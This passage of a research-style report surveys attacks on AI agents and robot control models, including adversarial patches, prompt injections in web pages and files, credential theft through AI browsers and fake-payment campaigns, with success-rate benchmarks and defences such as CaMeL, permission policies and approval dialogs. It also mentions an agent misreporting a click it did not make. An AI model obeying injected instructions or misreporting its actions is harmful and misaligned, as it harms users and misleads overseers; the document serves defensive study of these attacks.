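| FastWAM | 95.5 | 62.3 | 32.5 |
| LaWAM | 99.0 | 92.3 | 36.8 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 86.0 | 38.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3 | 87.5 | 50.0 |
| π0 | 93.0 | 76.3 | 26.0 |

The patch worked much better on unfamiliar models than the altered product photographs did in Han, Li and colleagues' study of web agents, probably because any serious mistake is enough to make a robot fail.

The researchers tested whether they could choose which object the patch affected, using six tasks in which the robot had to handle two movable objects. They moved the patch from under the first object to under the second. The robots then completed only 2% to 3% of the tasks, depending on the version of the patch, but in 87% to 90% of the failures they had handled the first object correctly.

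This result fits the claim that the patch's position determines which object the robot mishandles, but a patch with a delayed effect could produce the same result if the robot handles the objects in order. A stronger test would also put the patch under the first object and count how often the robot still handled the second one correctly.

Even if the claim is right, the attacker chooses only which object the robot mishandles, not what happens to it. The evidence that an attacker can choose the object comes from simulation. The researchers report that printed patches disrupted a real robot's tasks, which is a weaker result than choosing the object.

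### Retraining the model's vision

Simple image processing does little against these patches. In simulations by Wang, Han and colleagues, OpenVLA's average failure rate under attack was 79.2% with compressed camera images, 80.2% with blurred ones and 81.0% with neither change.

Xu, Koh and colleagues retrained OpenVLA's visual encoder, which converts images into numbers for the rest of the model. They trained it to produce nearly the same numbers for a scene with or without a patch. The table shows failure rates on LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

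| Task group | No patch, before (%) | No patch, after (%) | Patch, before (%) | Patch, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.1 | 17.9 | 100.0 | 39.4 |
| Object | 12.0 | 17.3 | 100.0 | 58.6 |
| Goal | 26.9 | 22.8 | 100.0 | 73.9 |
| Long | 48.1 | 49.0 | 100.0 | 91.2 |

Retraining raised the average failure rate on ordinary tasks by less than two percentage points. It removed nearly all the harm from random patches but much less of the harm from purpose-made ones, especially on long tasks. It also lowered the average failure rate under two older attacks, which the researchers had not used for the retraining, by 19 and 36 points. A harder test would be a patch designed specifically for the retrained encoder.

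Extra cameras may also help. Yang, Liu and colleagues found that their ball did roughly half as much damage in simulation when only one of the robot's three cameras could see it. But an attacker who can put an object in the middle of the workspace may be able to get it into every camera's view.

### Speed limits, separation and independent stops

Some safeguards work even when the model is wrong. Huang, Wang and colleagues describe several from ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that work alongside people. A monitored stop halts the robot when someone enters its workspace. Speed and separation monitoring lets both work at once but slows the robot as the person gets closer. Power and force limiting limits how hard the robot can press or hit, partly through soft surfaces and rounded edges.

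Suppose a patch makes a robot arm swing towards a worker. A separate sensor, such as a light curtain (a row of beams that detects anything crossing it), can stop the arm without relying on the misled model. If the arm stops too late, a force limit can make the impact less serious. This protection depends on the safety system being independent. If that system uses the same camera and a similar vision model to detect people, the patch might mislead both models.

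These safeguards mainly protect people who are near the robot. They might not react if the arm put a hot pan on a plastic tray in an empty kitchen. A force limit also helps less when the robot is holding a knife, which can cause serious injury with little force.

Stopping isn't always safe either. A drone that stops its motors in the air will fall, and a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash, so these machines need a safe way to finish the manoeuvre. In the attacks that freeze an arm, the attacker wants the arm to stop.

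Household devices can have independent limits too. A boiler's thermostat can keep the water below a set temperature whatever the assistant commands. An equivalent limit for a window is harder to design, because whether the window should be open depends on who is at home and who is outside.

Huang, Wang and colleagues turned the ideas in the specification into three conditions for safe movement:

‖x_robot − x_person‖ > d

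v_robot ≤ v₁ and v_object ≤ v₂

C ∩ F = ∅

The first keeps a dangerous tool at the end of the arm at least a distance d from people. The second limits the speed of the arm and of objects around it. The third requires that C, the set of things the robot touches, and F, the set of things it must not touch, have nothing in common.

Attacks that altered the visual input of two robot-control models, ACT and Baku, caused safety violations in 50% to 67% of cases, depending on the category. These rates measure how often the misled models' actions were unsafe, without accounting for whether an independent safety system would have stopped them.

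Such a system could check the first two conditions with distance and speed sensors. The third is harder to check because the system must recognise what the robot is about to touch. If it does this with a camera and a vision model, an attacker may be able to mislead it as well.

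## What success rates measure and what has been seen in use

Published attack success rates range from zero to 100%, and they can differ widely even for one model in one document. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) reports two tests of hidden instructions in coding tasks. In one, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 0.3% chance of success. In the other, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded at least once in 31 of 40 scenarios. The results are compatible because the tests used different attacks, scenarios and numbers of attempts.

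### Why rates are hard to compare

Studies measure success at different points between the model's output and its effects, which is why the image patches from Liu, Sun and colleagues had a success rate of 84.5% by one measure and 20.3% by another. Success rates also depend on the attacker's access to the model. The altered photographs from Han, Li and colleagues worked far less often on models from other families than on the models used to prepare them.

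Tests also differ in whether the attacker adapts. The 0.2% success rate for injected commands in Choi and colleagues' study, compared with 49.1% for forged data, came from fixed, public texts. Attackers described as "adaptive" may also have adapted to different things. Gray Swan, the security company behind the 200-attempt coding test, trained its attacker on the test scenarios using earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the new ones, so it had adapted to the scenarios but not to Fable 5.1.

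An attack success rate reported for one model may partly reflect another model's behavior. When Fable 5.1's safety classifiers block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer instead, as happened in about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs on Gray Swan's public benchmark. The two models resisted the attacks about equally well, so the switch didn't change the success rate much. But a user would still want to know how well the older model does the work, which is one reason to report benign utility alongside the attack success rate.

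### How a low rate adds up

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. The probability of at least one success in k attempts is:

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1%, the attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding within 10 attempts and a 63.4% chance within 100.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If an attack works 2% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the others, the average success rate is still 1%. But after 100 attempts in each scenario, the attacker has succeeded in only about 43% of them, and more attempts can't raise that share above 50%.

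Measured results for three Claude models follow the same pattern. The table compares them with the formula. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and VentureBeat reported those for Opus 4.6 controlling a graphical interface. "Probes" are detectors for injected instructions in what the agent reads.

| Test | Success per attempt (%) | Attempts | Formula (%) | Measured (%) |
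|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 10 | 38.2 | 33.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 100 | 99.2 | 63 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8 | 200 | nearly 100 | 78.6 |
| Fable 5.1, coding | 9.26 | 200 | nearly 100 | 77.5 |
| Fable 5.1, coding with probes | 2.05 | 200 | 98.4 | 45.0 |

The formula's estimate is close for ten attempts but much too high for a hundred or more, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. It can also be too low, because an attacker who learns from each failure may do better on later attempts than on the first. In practice, repeated attempts against one target also make it more likely that someone notices.

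Attackers can also try many targets at once. Anthropic points out that someone can send one malicious email to a thousand inboxes. If an agent reads each copy and the attack works on 0.1% of them, the attacker can expect one success on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But agents with the same model and similar settings may mostly resist together or fail together, so the attacker might usually get no successes and occasionally get many.

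### What developers publish

Gray Swan's public benchmark grew out of competitions in which participants wrote injection attacks against leading models. Gray Swan worked with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and model developers. The version in the September system card has 37 scenarios covering coding, tool use and control of graphical interfaces. The attackers' goals include stealing private data, destroying files and moving money.

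Gray Swan removed duplicates from the participants' entries and kept 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models. This selection makes the benchmark harder than a random sample of entries. But the test is easier for models the competitors did not target, because the attacks were written for other models. Targeted models usually do worse, so Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitions did not target.

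The table shows Anthropic's results for three models tested without probes. The first three columns give the probability that an attacker from the public benchmark succeeds within the number of attempts in the column heading. The last two columns come from the separate 200-attempt coding test.

| Model | 1 attempt (%) | 10 attempts (%) | 15 attempts (%) | Coding: successful attempts (%) | Coding: scenarios with a success |
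|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 9.26 | 31 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 9.70 | 31 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 2.68 | 27 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did best on the public benchmark but much worse than Opus 5 on the coding test. Claude Sonnet 5 did even better than Opus 5 on the coding test, where 0.3% of attack attempts against it succeeded, with at least one success in 7 of 40 scenarios. The public benchmark alone could therefore mislead someone choosing the safest model for a coding agent.

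Anthropic describes the coding test as deliberately generous to the attacker, who trains on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Most real attackers have neither advantage, so the result of 31 out of 40 is better evidence that weaknesses exist than of how often attackers will exploit them.

On the public benchmark, Fable 5.1 was weakest on graphical interfaces, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use. Differences in testing complicate comparisons with other developers' models. Qwen 3.8, for example, did not take the graphical-interface part, so its average leaves out the area where Fable 5.1 did worst. Claude also ran with its standard blocking classifiers, while the other models ran with whatever safeguards their public versions include. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an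 attack success rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

The benchmark also changes. In July, the attack success rate at 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder, and 2.8% for Fable 5. By September, the rates were 4.8% and 6.5%. Between the two reports, the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the test set-up changed, so the higher rates probably do not mean that the models became less secure.

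The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true share of vulnerable ones could still be about 2%. How Anthropic produced the attacks matters more. Its September browser test reused attacks developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. If the July test of Opus 5 did the same, its result shows that Opus 5 resists attacks that worked on its predecessor, but is weaker evidence of how it would handle attacks developed against Opus 5 directly.

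Anthropic published more about injection testing than OpenAI, Google or Meta when VentureBeat compared their safety documents in June 2026. Its tests covered tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 covered only connectors, which link the model to outside services, and used known attacks. Google's documents for Gemini 3 had no injection results, and Meta used the 97 tasks of AgentDojo. These models now have successors, but the differences between the documents show why a buyer in mid-2026 could not use the developers' own figures to compare browser agents.

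### An outside benchmark

*FrontierBreach* is a third-party comparison of models by the security company PromptArmor. It added attacks to long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The attackers' goals included stealing data, installing ransomware and manipulating systems without permission. The table shows some of the results, with k = 5 for every model.

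| Model | Attack success (%) | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4 | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3 | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6 | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0 | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0 | ±4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3 | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3 | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4 | ±4.0 |

Opus 5 allows the most direct comparison with Anthropic's figures. Its rate is 10.0% on PromptArmor's test but 3.6% on Gray Swan's, even with ten attempts. The rankings also differ, partly because Anthropic's September comparison did not include Gemini 4. Claude leads in Anthropic's chart but trails two Gemini models and GPT-6 Astra on PromptArmor's test. The gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra is well within the margins of error, but the gap between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon is probably real for these tasks.

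Both publishers have a commercial interest in the results. Anthropic sells Claude, and PromptArmor sells security services and advertises its benchmark as having the highest success rates against leading models. Both sets of results still show that the best recent models resist most of these attacks, but none resists all of them. Success rates also become outdated quickly, as Grok's fell from 91.4% to 33.3% between versions 4.5 and 4.7. Newer models are not always safer, though. Kimi K3 had a rate of 31.4%, and the later K3.1 Pro had a rate of 50.0%.

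### Demonstrations on AI browsers

Benchmarks usually test a model in an agent that the testers built. Demonstrations on real products include the vendor's own safeguards, but they rarely come with success rates.

In June 2026, researchers at the security company LayerX tested six AI browsers and browser plugins, including ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension. A malicious web page convinced the agents that they were playing a game. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that all six then copied login credentials from the user's account on another site and sent them to the attacker. The credentials were in a test file, so nobody lost anything.

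LayerX said that OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, that Perplexity closed the report without acting, and that Anthropic attempted a fix that did not work. The other three vendors did not respond. Atlas's random identifiers had protected it from Choi and colleagues' forged buttons, but could not stop a page from misleading the agent about what it was doing.

The LayerX attack moved data from one website to another. Browsers normally limit this with the same-origin policy, which stops code on one site from reading data on another. An agent can bypass this policy by reading one page and typing what it found into the next. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) tested this systematically and found that current agentic browsers frequently violate the policy. However, a violation is not always an attack, since a user may ask an agent to copy an address from an email into a shop's order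 form.

*BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes an attack, disclosed in September, in which malicious browser extensions could manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. The user must already have such an extension in the browser, so this attack needs more access than one delivered through a web page.

### Attacks found on websites

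Attackers have also started putting instructions for agents on live websites. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports web-based injections seen in circulation. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes two campaigns and gives more detailed evidence on payments.

The first campaign used a fake software documentation page. Text hidden from human visitors told agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and the site accepted cards and cryptocurrency. Zscaler linked the page to ten GitHub repositories that pointed to similar sites. The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told models to treat the imitation as the official site.

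To test whether the payment scam could work, Zscaler built its own agent and gave it a payment tool with no spending limit. It tried 26 models in a sandbox with no real money. Four of them made the payment: two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Zscaler does not say how many times it ran each model, so the test doesn't show how reliably the scam works on those four.

In the DeBank test, the models only had to judge which sites were trustworthy. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each accepted the fake site in one of the set-ups, but no model did when it could also see the real site. A wrong judgement could lead to a harmful action later, but this test did not include any such action.

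Zscaler describes these results as "measurable real-world impact". The websites were real, but the only agents shown to have complied were Zscaler's own. The scam's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but all were larger than the amount the site requested, and Zscaler suggests that the attacker may have used the wallet in earlier scams. Card payments would not appear in the wallet, and Zscaler reports no figures for them. Its evidence therefore does not show whether any outside agent paid.

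Some accounts of the campaigns go further. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, says that the campaigns caused agents to make unauthorised payments and led to financial losses. The entry is labelled as AI-generated, with a warning that it does not represent the OECD's official views. An estimate of losses based on such entries would include a loss that Zscaler did not find.

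### Why confirmed losses are scarce

A loss becomes public only if the user notices it, traces it to something the agent read, and reports it. Users may not notice small payments. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the attackers may have chosen sums of $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. A developer who does notice a $3 software charge may assume that the agent needed the software.

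Tracing the cause is even harder. Agents in the experiments often completed both the user's task and the attacker's. In Xu's tests, Claude reported that it had clicked "Place Order" when the click had landed elsewhere. Many users will have only the agent's summary, and the malicious page may have changed or disappeared by the time they look.

The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that small unauthorized payments, leaked addresses and purchases from the wrong seller are rare. It is somewhat better evidence that large thefts are rare, because people usually notice when a lot of money is missing. If attackers were regularly emptying accounts through agents, some victims would probably have identified the cause. Even then, a bank might record the theft as ordinary card fraud, and a company might keep it quiet.

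Successful attacks could also be rare because attackers have had few suitable targets. The payment scam needed an agent that visited the page, ran on a vulnerable model and could spend money without asking. Zscaler does not report how many agents visited, so it is unclear whether they refused to pay or never came. The page also offered the fake key to human developers, which suggests that the attacker was not relying on agents alone. If losses have been low because there are few targets, they could rise as more people let agents spend money, even if models keep improving on benchmarks.

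## Defences and what they cost

Developers can try to stop an unintended action by changing the model, the text it reads, how it plans, its permissions or the checks an action must pass. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* covers 41 papers on such defences and tests eight of the defences. None of the eight protected the agent reliably while keeping delays short and letting it perform well on ordinary tasks. Some of those that supervised the agent's actions cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent.

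The survey also argues that common benchmarks understate how much some defences reduce an agent's usefulness. In most benchmark tasks, the user's request contains everything the agent needs to make a plan. Real users also ask agents to follow a configuration file, or to act differently depending on whether a page shows an item as in stock. A defence that suppresses outside content lowers benchmark scores only slightly but makes the agent fail at tasks like these.

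### Training the model and filtering what it reads

Developers can train a model to obey only its developer and its user, and to treat everything else as data. This defence assumes that an attack is a command placed where only data should be. It now appears to work well against such attacks, since GPT-5.2 had a failure rate of 0.2% in tests by Choi and colleagues. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in its original browser test succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without additional safeguards. Anthropic developed that test for the extension's pilot version, so the result mainly shows that older attacks no longer work.

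This training does not teach a model to tell which parts of an email came from the mail service and which came from the sender. It also does not protect against altered product photographs or screens that change before a click. Choi and colleagues suggest also training models to separate trusted from untrusted data, though a model might still accept forgeries unlike the ones it was trained on.

An input filter is a classifier that reads incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an injection, so it depends on attacks having recognisable wording. Choi and colleagues tested Llama Prompt Guard 2, which caught 326 of 935 injected commands (34.9%) but none of 108 data injections, because the forged records contained nothing it was trained to detect.

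Filters can also stop agents from completing legitimate tasks. In *AgentVisor*, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several defences on AgentDojo with no attack under way. The agent completed 85.0% of its tasks with no defence, 62.5% with spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can recognise it, and 40.0% with a filter based on the small language model DeBERTa. The filter ended the task whenever it detected an injection, so every false alarm left a task unfinished.

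Tests that use a fixed set of attacks probably overstate how well filters and markings protect agents. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences, including spotlighting. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) argues that catching 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. That is a good reason not to rely on a filter alone, but it can still be useful as one of several layers.

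### Checking whether an action fits the request

In another kind of defence, the agent proposes an action and a second model judges whether it serves the user's request. This can catch an agent that is about to forward private messages when the user only wanted a summary.

If the second model reads everything the agent has read, the attacker's text can mislead it too. LlamaFirewall AlignmentCheck, which works this way, approved 94 of Choi and colleagues' 108 data injections and referred the other 14 to a person.

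Ying and colleagues therefore keep outside content away from the checker in their system, AgentVisor. The checker receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, a short structured record of earlier steps and the proposed tool call. It checks whether the tool suits the assistant's role, whether the call serves one of the user's goals, and whether the arguments match the people and things the user named. If the call fails a check, the agent gets an explanation and one chance to revise the call.

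AgentVisor reduced the attack success rate to 0.65% and lowered the agent's performance on ordinary tasks by only 1.45% on average. But the tests used only hand-written attacks and did not include an attacker who adapts to the defence. In the tests with outside content, six of the seven attack types succeeded less than 4% of the time even without a defence, which left little room for improvement.

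Neither design works well against attacks that stay within the user's request, such as the comment forged to look like a maintainer's. A checker can't determine who wrote the comment without seeing it, but if it does see it, it may misread it as the agent did. A changed screen is even harder to catch, because the proposed click is correct.

A checker's success can also depend on how the harness describes the action. In the shopping attack with the forged "read more" button, the click would land on the purchase button. A checker given only the model's description of the click would probably approve it. If the harness looked up the element and gave the checker its real label, the checker would have good reason to reject the click, since the user asked only for a summary of the reviews.

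### Fixing the plan before reading anything

An agent can also write its plan from the user's request alone and follow it without adding steps. An injected command to send an email then fails if the plan contains no email. This defence assumes that the request reveals which steps the task needs. Attackers can also still manipulate the names, addresses and identifiers that the agent fills in from what it reads. IsolateGPT, a system of this kind, reduced the success rate of data injections only from 49.1% to 40.7%. Fixing these details in advance would block more attacks, but the agent could no longer adapt to what it finds.

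In 2023, Willison proposed a stricter separation called the Dual LLM pattern. A privileged model sees only trusted instructions and chooses the tool calls. A quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools. The privileged model receives the quarantined model's results only as named placeholders, so it can tell the software to display a summary without reading it.

When a quarantined model handles untrusted text, hidden commands cannot reach the model that chooses the actions. But the quarantined model can still return a wrong answer, such as a false address or price, which the agent would then use in a correctly chosen step. Defences of this kind also give up some of an agent's flexibility. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper whose patterns deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

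### Limiting what the agent may do

Permission limits can work even when the model has been completely fooled, but only if someone can specify in advance what a task requires. According to *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), a system called Progent uses the user's request to generate a policy that grants as few privileges as possible, then enforces it on later tool calls. In Choi and colleagues' tests, Progent blocked data injections when its policy restricted the argument that the attacker had corrupted. A policy can fix the name of the person to pay if the user gives it, but has to leave it open if the name is on an invoice the agent has yet to read.

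The software can also withdraw permissions during a task. In Dongol's example, an assistant looks up an account number and then summarises an email. It loses the ability to fetch web pages as soon as it reads the email, so an injected command cannot send the account number out in a web request. Dongol proved that injections cannot add leaks if the software withdraws every tool an injection could call, no later than when the agent first reads untrusted content.

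The proof applies to agents with a plan fixed in advance and to injections that each trigger a single call. It covers leaks of information but not other unintended actions, such as buying the wrong kettle. If the defence removes an assistant's tool for sending email, the assistant can't reply to an email it has just read.

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) puts the language model in a process that cannot carry out actions. A separate process checks each proposed action, mostly against fixed rules, and saves the current state before any destructive action so that it can undo the damage. Fokou assumed the model was already under the attacker's control and sent 280 attacks directly to the checking process, which blocked 98.9% of them by default and all of them at its strictest setting.

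Fokou designed both the system and the tests, so an outside evaluation would be stronger evidence. General rules are also little help in judging whether a particular purchase is the one the user wanted. Undoing an action works for a deleted file but not for an email that someone has already read.

### How CaMeL follows data from source to action

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, adds data-flow tracking to the Dual LLM pattern. Its software labels data by origin and restricts what data from each origin may influence. Willison gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

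1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the latest email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches labels that record where it came from and who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter stores the address in a variable that the privileged model never sees.
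4. The interpreter gives the address the same labels as the email, because the address came from it.
5. Before the reminder goes out, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their labels. In this example, the assistant may send email only to a trusted recipient. If the address is unknown, the assistant can ask the user to approve it.

An attacker's email might still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address for Bob. CaMeL does not prevent that mistake, but it records that the address came from an untrusted email, so the policy can stop the message.

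In simplified form, if the program computes a value z from x and y, the labels L combine:

L(z) = L(x) ∪ L(y)

Anything derived from untrusted data therefore counts as untrusted too. CaMeL's strict mode also tracks influence through decisions. If a condition c determined whether the step ran, the rule becomes:

L(z) = L(x) ∪ L(y) ∪ L(c)

Suppose a user asks an agent to order a particular kettle if its reviews are good. The kettle's name comes from the user, so in normal mode the order contains only trusted values and the policy allows it. But strangers wrote the reviews that determine whether the order happens. In strict mode the order inherits the reviews' label, and the policy can refuse it. That policy would also refuse the order when every review is honest, which helps explain why strict mode prevents so many ordinary tasks.

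Users must also specify and maintain the policies, as the CaMeL paper acknowledges in a passage Willison quotes. Each policy applies to one tool call at a time, so rules about a whole task are awkward to express. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the complete program before any tool runs. This check can enforce a rule such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. If a program breaks the rule, the model can rewrite the program. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

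### What label tracking misses

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies gaps in CaMeL's tracking. A program can reveal something by not taking a step, and CaMeL's labels do not always record this. The tracking also covers only what happens inside the interpreter, not the ordinary code around it. Garby and colleagues built an alternative in which a computer-checked proof covers the software that runs the agent.

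The researchers also reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With its policies switched on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 37.5% of ordinary task runs, about half as many as without them. The researchers' own agent, Randori, completed roughly as many as CaMeL without policies, while keeping its protection on. Randori can explicitly mark an untrusted value as acceptable for a particular use, and it decides this before reading any untrusted data. For example, if the user asks it to pay the bill described in a file, it can accept the file's payment details.

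Attacks succeeded against Randori in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Garby and colleagues report that four independent systems have trouble with such cases, which they regard as a general limit of data-flow defences. Labels show where a payment request came from but not whether it is legitimate. A rule against using the file would stop the attack but would also prevent the agent from completing the task.

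AgentDojo's attacks make some of these results look better than they are. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool or file that a plan for the user's task would never include. Separating planning from reading defeats most of those attacks by itself, so the other 47 are a better test of the labels and policies.

### Agents that use screens, and agents that use other agents

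CaMeL was designed for tools with clear meanings, such as one that sends an email. A click at a point on the screen could log in, delete a file or buy something, so it is hard to write a policy for which clicks to allow. CaMeL's privileged model also has to plan without seeing the screen.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model writes a program with a branch for each expected situation, such as a cookie notice or a browser that is already open. A quarantined model looks at the screen and reports which situation applies. These programs averaged about 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks. On OSWorld, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models and improved the performance of some small open models by up to 19%.

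An attacker cannot add a new branch to the program, but can influence which existing branch it follows by deceiving the model that looks at the screen. An advertisement might be disguised as a cookie notice. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second vision model, and found weaknesses in both checks. Altered images and deceptive page elements therefore remain a problem even when the plan is safe from injected commands.

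Dividing a task among several protected agents can also undo the protection. In an experiment in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), a user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent fetched the applicants' records, which contained an injected command, and another handled messaging. Each agent ran its own copy of CaMeL. The coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which trusted the whole request and also sent the data to an outside address.

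Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing instructions and untrusted data between agents separately, with the data's labels attached. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time when each agent had its own copy, and never with the fix. The fix lowered performance on ordinary tasks, though only modestly for the strongest models. The failure seems rare among these attacks, but it shows that protecting each agent does not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

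*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces many agent failures to a loss of separation between the agent and its user, its tools, its means of carrying out actions, other agents, or the wider environment. In the job-applicant experiment, each agent kept instructions separate from data internally, but that separation failed between agents.

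### Seven kinds of defence against the same forgeries

Choi and colleagues compared defences on one model, GPT-5.2, using their 108 data injections. The last column shows the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack, for the four set-ups where they reported this figure.

| Defence | Software tested | Successful data injections (%) | Ordinary tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
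| None added | Basic agent | 49.1 | 86.5 |
| Input filter | Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 50.0 | |
| Check for fit with the request | LlamaFirewall AlignmentCheck | 45.4 | |
| Fixed plan | IsolateGPT | 40.7 | |
| Random identifiers | Random tags on field names | 28.7 | 83.3 |
| Separate planning and reading models | CaMeL without policies | 25.0 | |
| Data-flow tracking, normal mode | CaMeL | 23.1 | |
| Permission policies | Progent | 22.2 | 81.4 |
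| Data-flow tracking, strict mode | CaMeL | 0.0 | 36.5 |

Random identifiers and permission policies each stopped roughly half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and lowered the agent's score on ordinary tasks by about three to five percentage points. The small differences in the results mean little. One more attack succeeded with the input filter than with no defence, and the four defences between 22.2% and 28.7% are only seven attacks apart.

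The 23.1% for CaMeL's normal mode is not a fair measure of its design, because the software had a fault. Choi and colleagues found that when the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's reply, the value lost its "untrusted" label, so the policies let it through. They reported the fault to CaMeL's developers. A corrected version might do much better, but they give no results for one. Data-flow tracking also depends heavily on correct code, since one missing label can make a sound policy useless.

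None of the 108 attacks succeeded in strict mode, which is encouraging, but with a sample that size the true success rate could still be almost 3%. Some of the protection may also come from the agent doing less, since it completes only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks.

Strict mode is hard to accept for a general assistant, which would fail at more than half of the tasks it could otherwise do. It makes more sense for an agent that handles payments or private records, where a refused task does less damage than a wrong action. Randori's results suggest that developers can recover much of the lost performance by letting programs accept particular untrusted values. However, Garby and colleagues tested Randori against injected commands, not against Choi and colleagues' forged data. A forged value in a field the program accepts would probably get through.

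### Asking the user

Approval dialogs work only if users can recognise a wrong action from what the dialog shows them. In Choi and colleagues' demonstrations, users often could not. Claude in Chrome's dialog showed only that the agent would click an element, not which one or why, so a click to open the next page of reviews looked the same as a click on the purchase button.

The coding agents showed users more detail, but this made the forgery more convincing. Their dialogs included the model's reasoning, which was that the maintainer had recommended the command or that the code had passed review. This reasoning matched what the model had read, so users could not tell from it that the maintainer's comment or the review was fake. They could have checked the original page, but Choi and colleagues point out that this defeats the purpose of using an agent.

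A warning from another model can also mislead people. Of the 14 data injections that AlignmentCheck referred to a person, it identified the forged data as the problem in only one. In the other 13, a reviewer who investigated the stated reason and found it harmless might well have approved the action.

A better confirmation dialog would take its facts from the harness and the original service, whose records the forgeries did not alter, instead of from the model's description. For a click, the dialog could show the real element, such as "Buy Now", with the price and the seller. For a command, it could show which account posted the comment, as recorded by GitHub. For a merge, it could show that the agent had never fetched the code. The harness would need a record of which facts the agent relied on, which labels like CaMeL's could supply.

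An approval dialog should show exactly what the user is approving. Dongol describes an assistant that needs permission to send a reply. If the approval covers the next message, whatever it contains, an injected command can use it to send private data, and the monitor then blocks the reply the user wanted. If the approval covers the exact recipient and text, the assistant can send only that reply. The screen should also be checked again before an approved click, because the page may change while the user is reading the dialog.

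Willison and the CaMeL paper both warn that users who see constant approval requests start approving everything. Adding detail to the requests will not help once users have stopped reading them. CaMeL's email example avoids some of this by asking only when the recipient is unknown. An assistant could likewise ask about purchases and new payees but not ordinary page turns, as long as it classifies each action by what it actually does.

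### What browser makers deploy

Browser makers combine several of these defences. Google has added a "user alignment critic" to Chrome, a separate model that reviews the agent's proposed actions without access to untrusted content. Google Cloud says that the critic receives only metadata about each one and that CaMeL partly inspired the design. If the critic rejects an action, the planning model has to revise its plan, and 9to5Google reports that repeated failures return control to the user.

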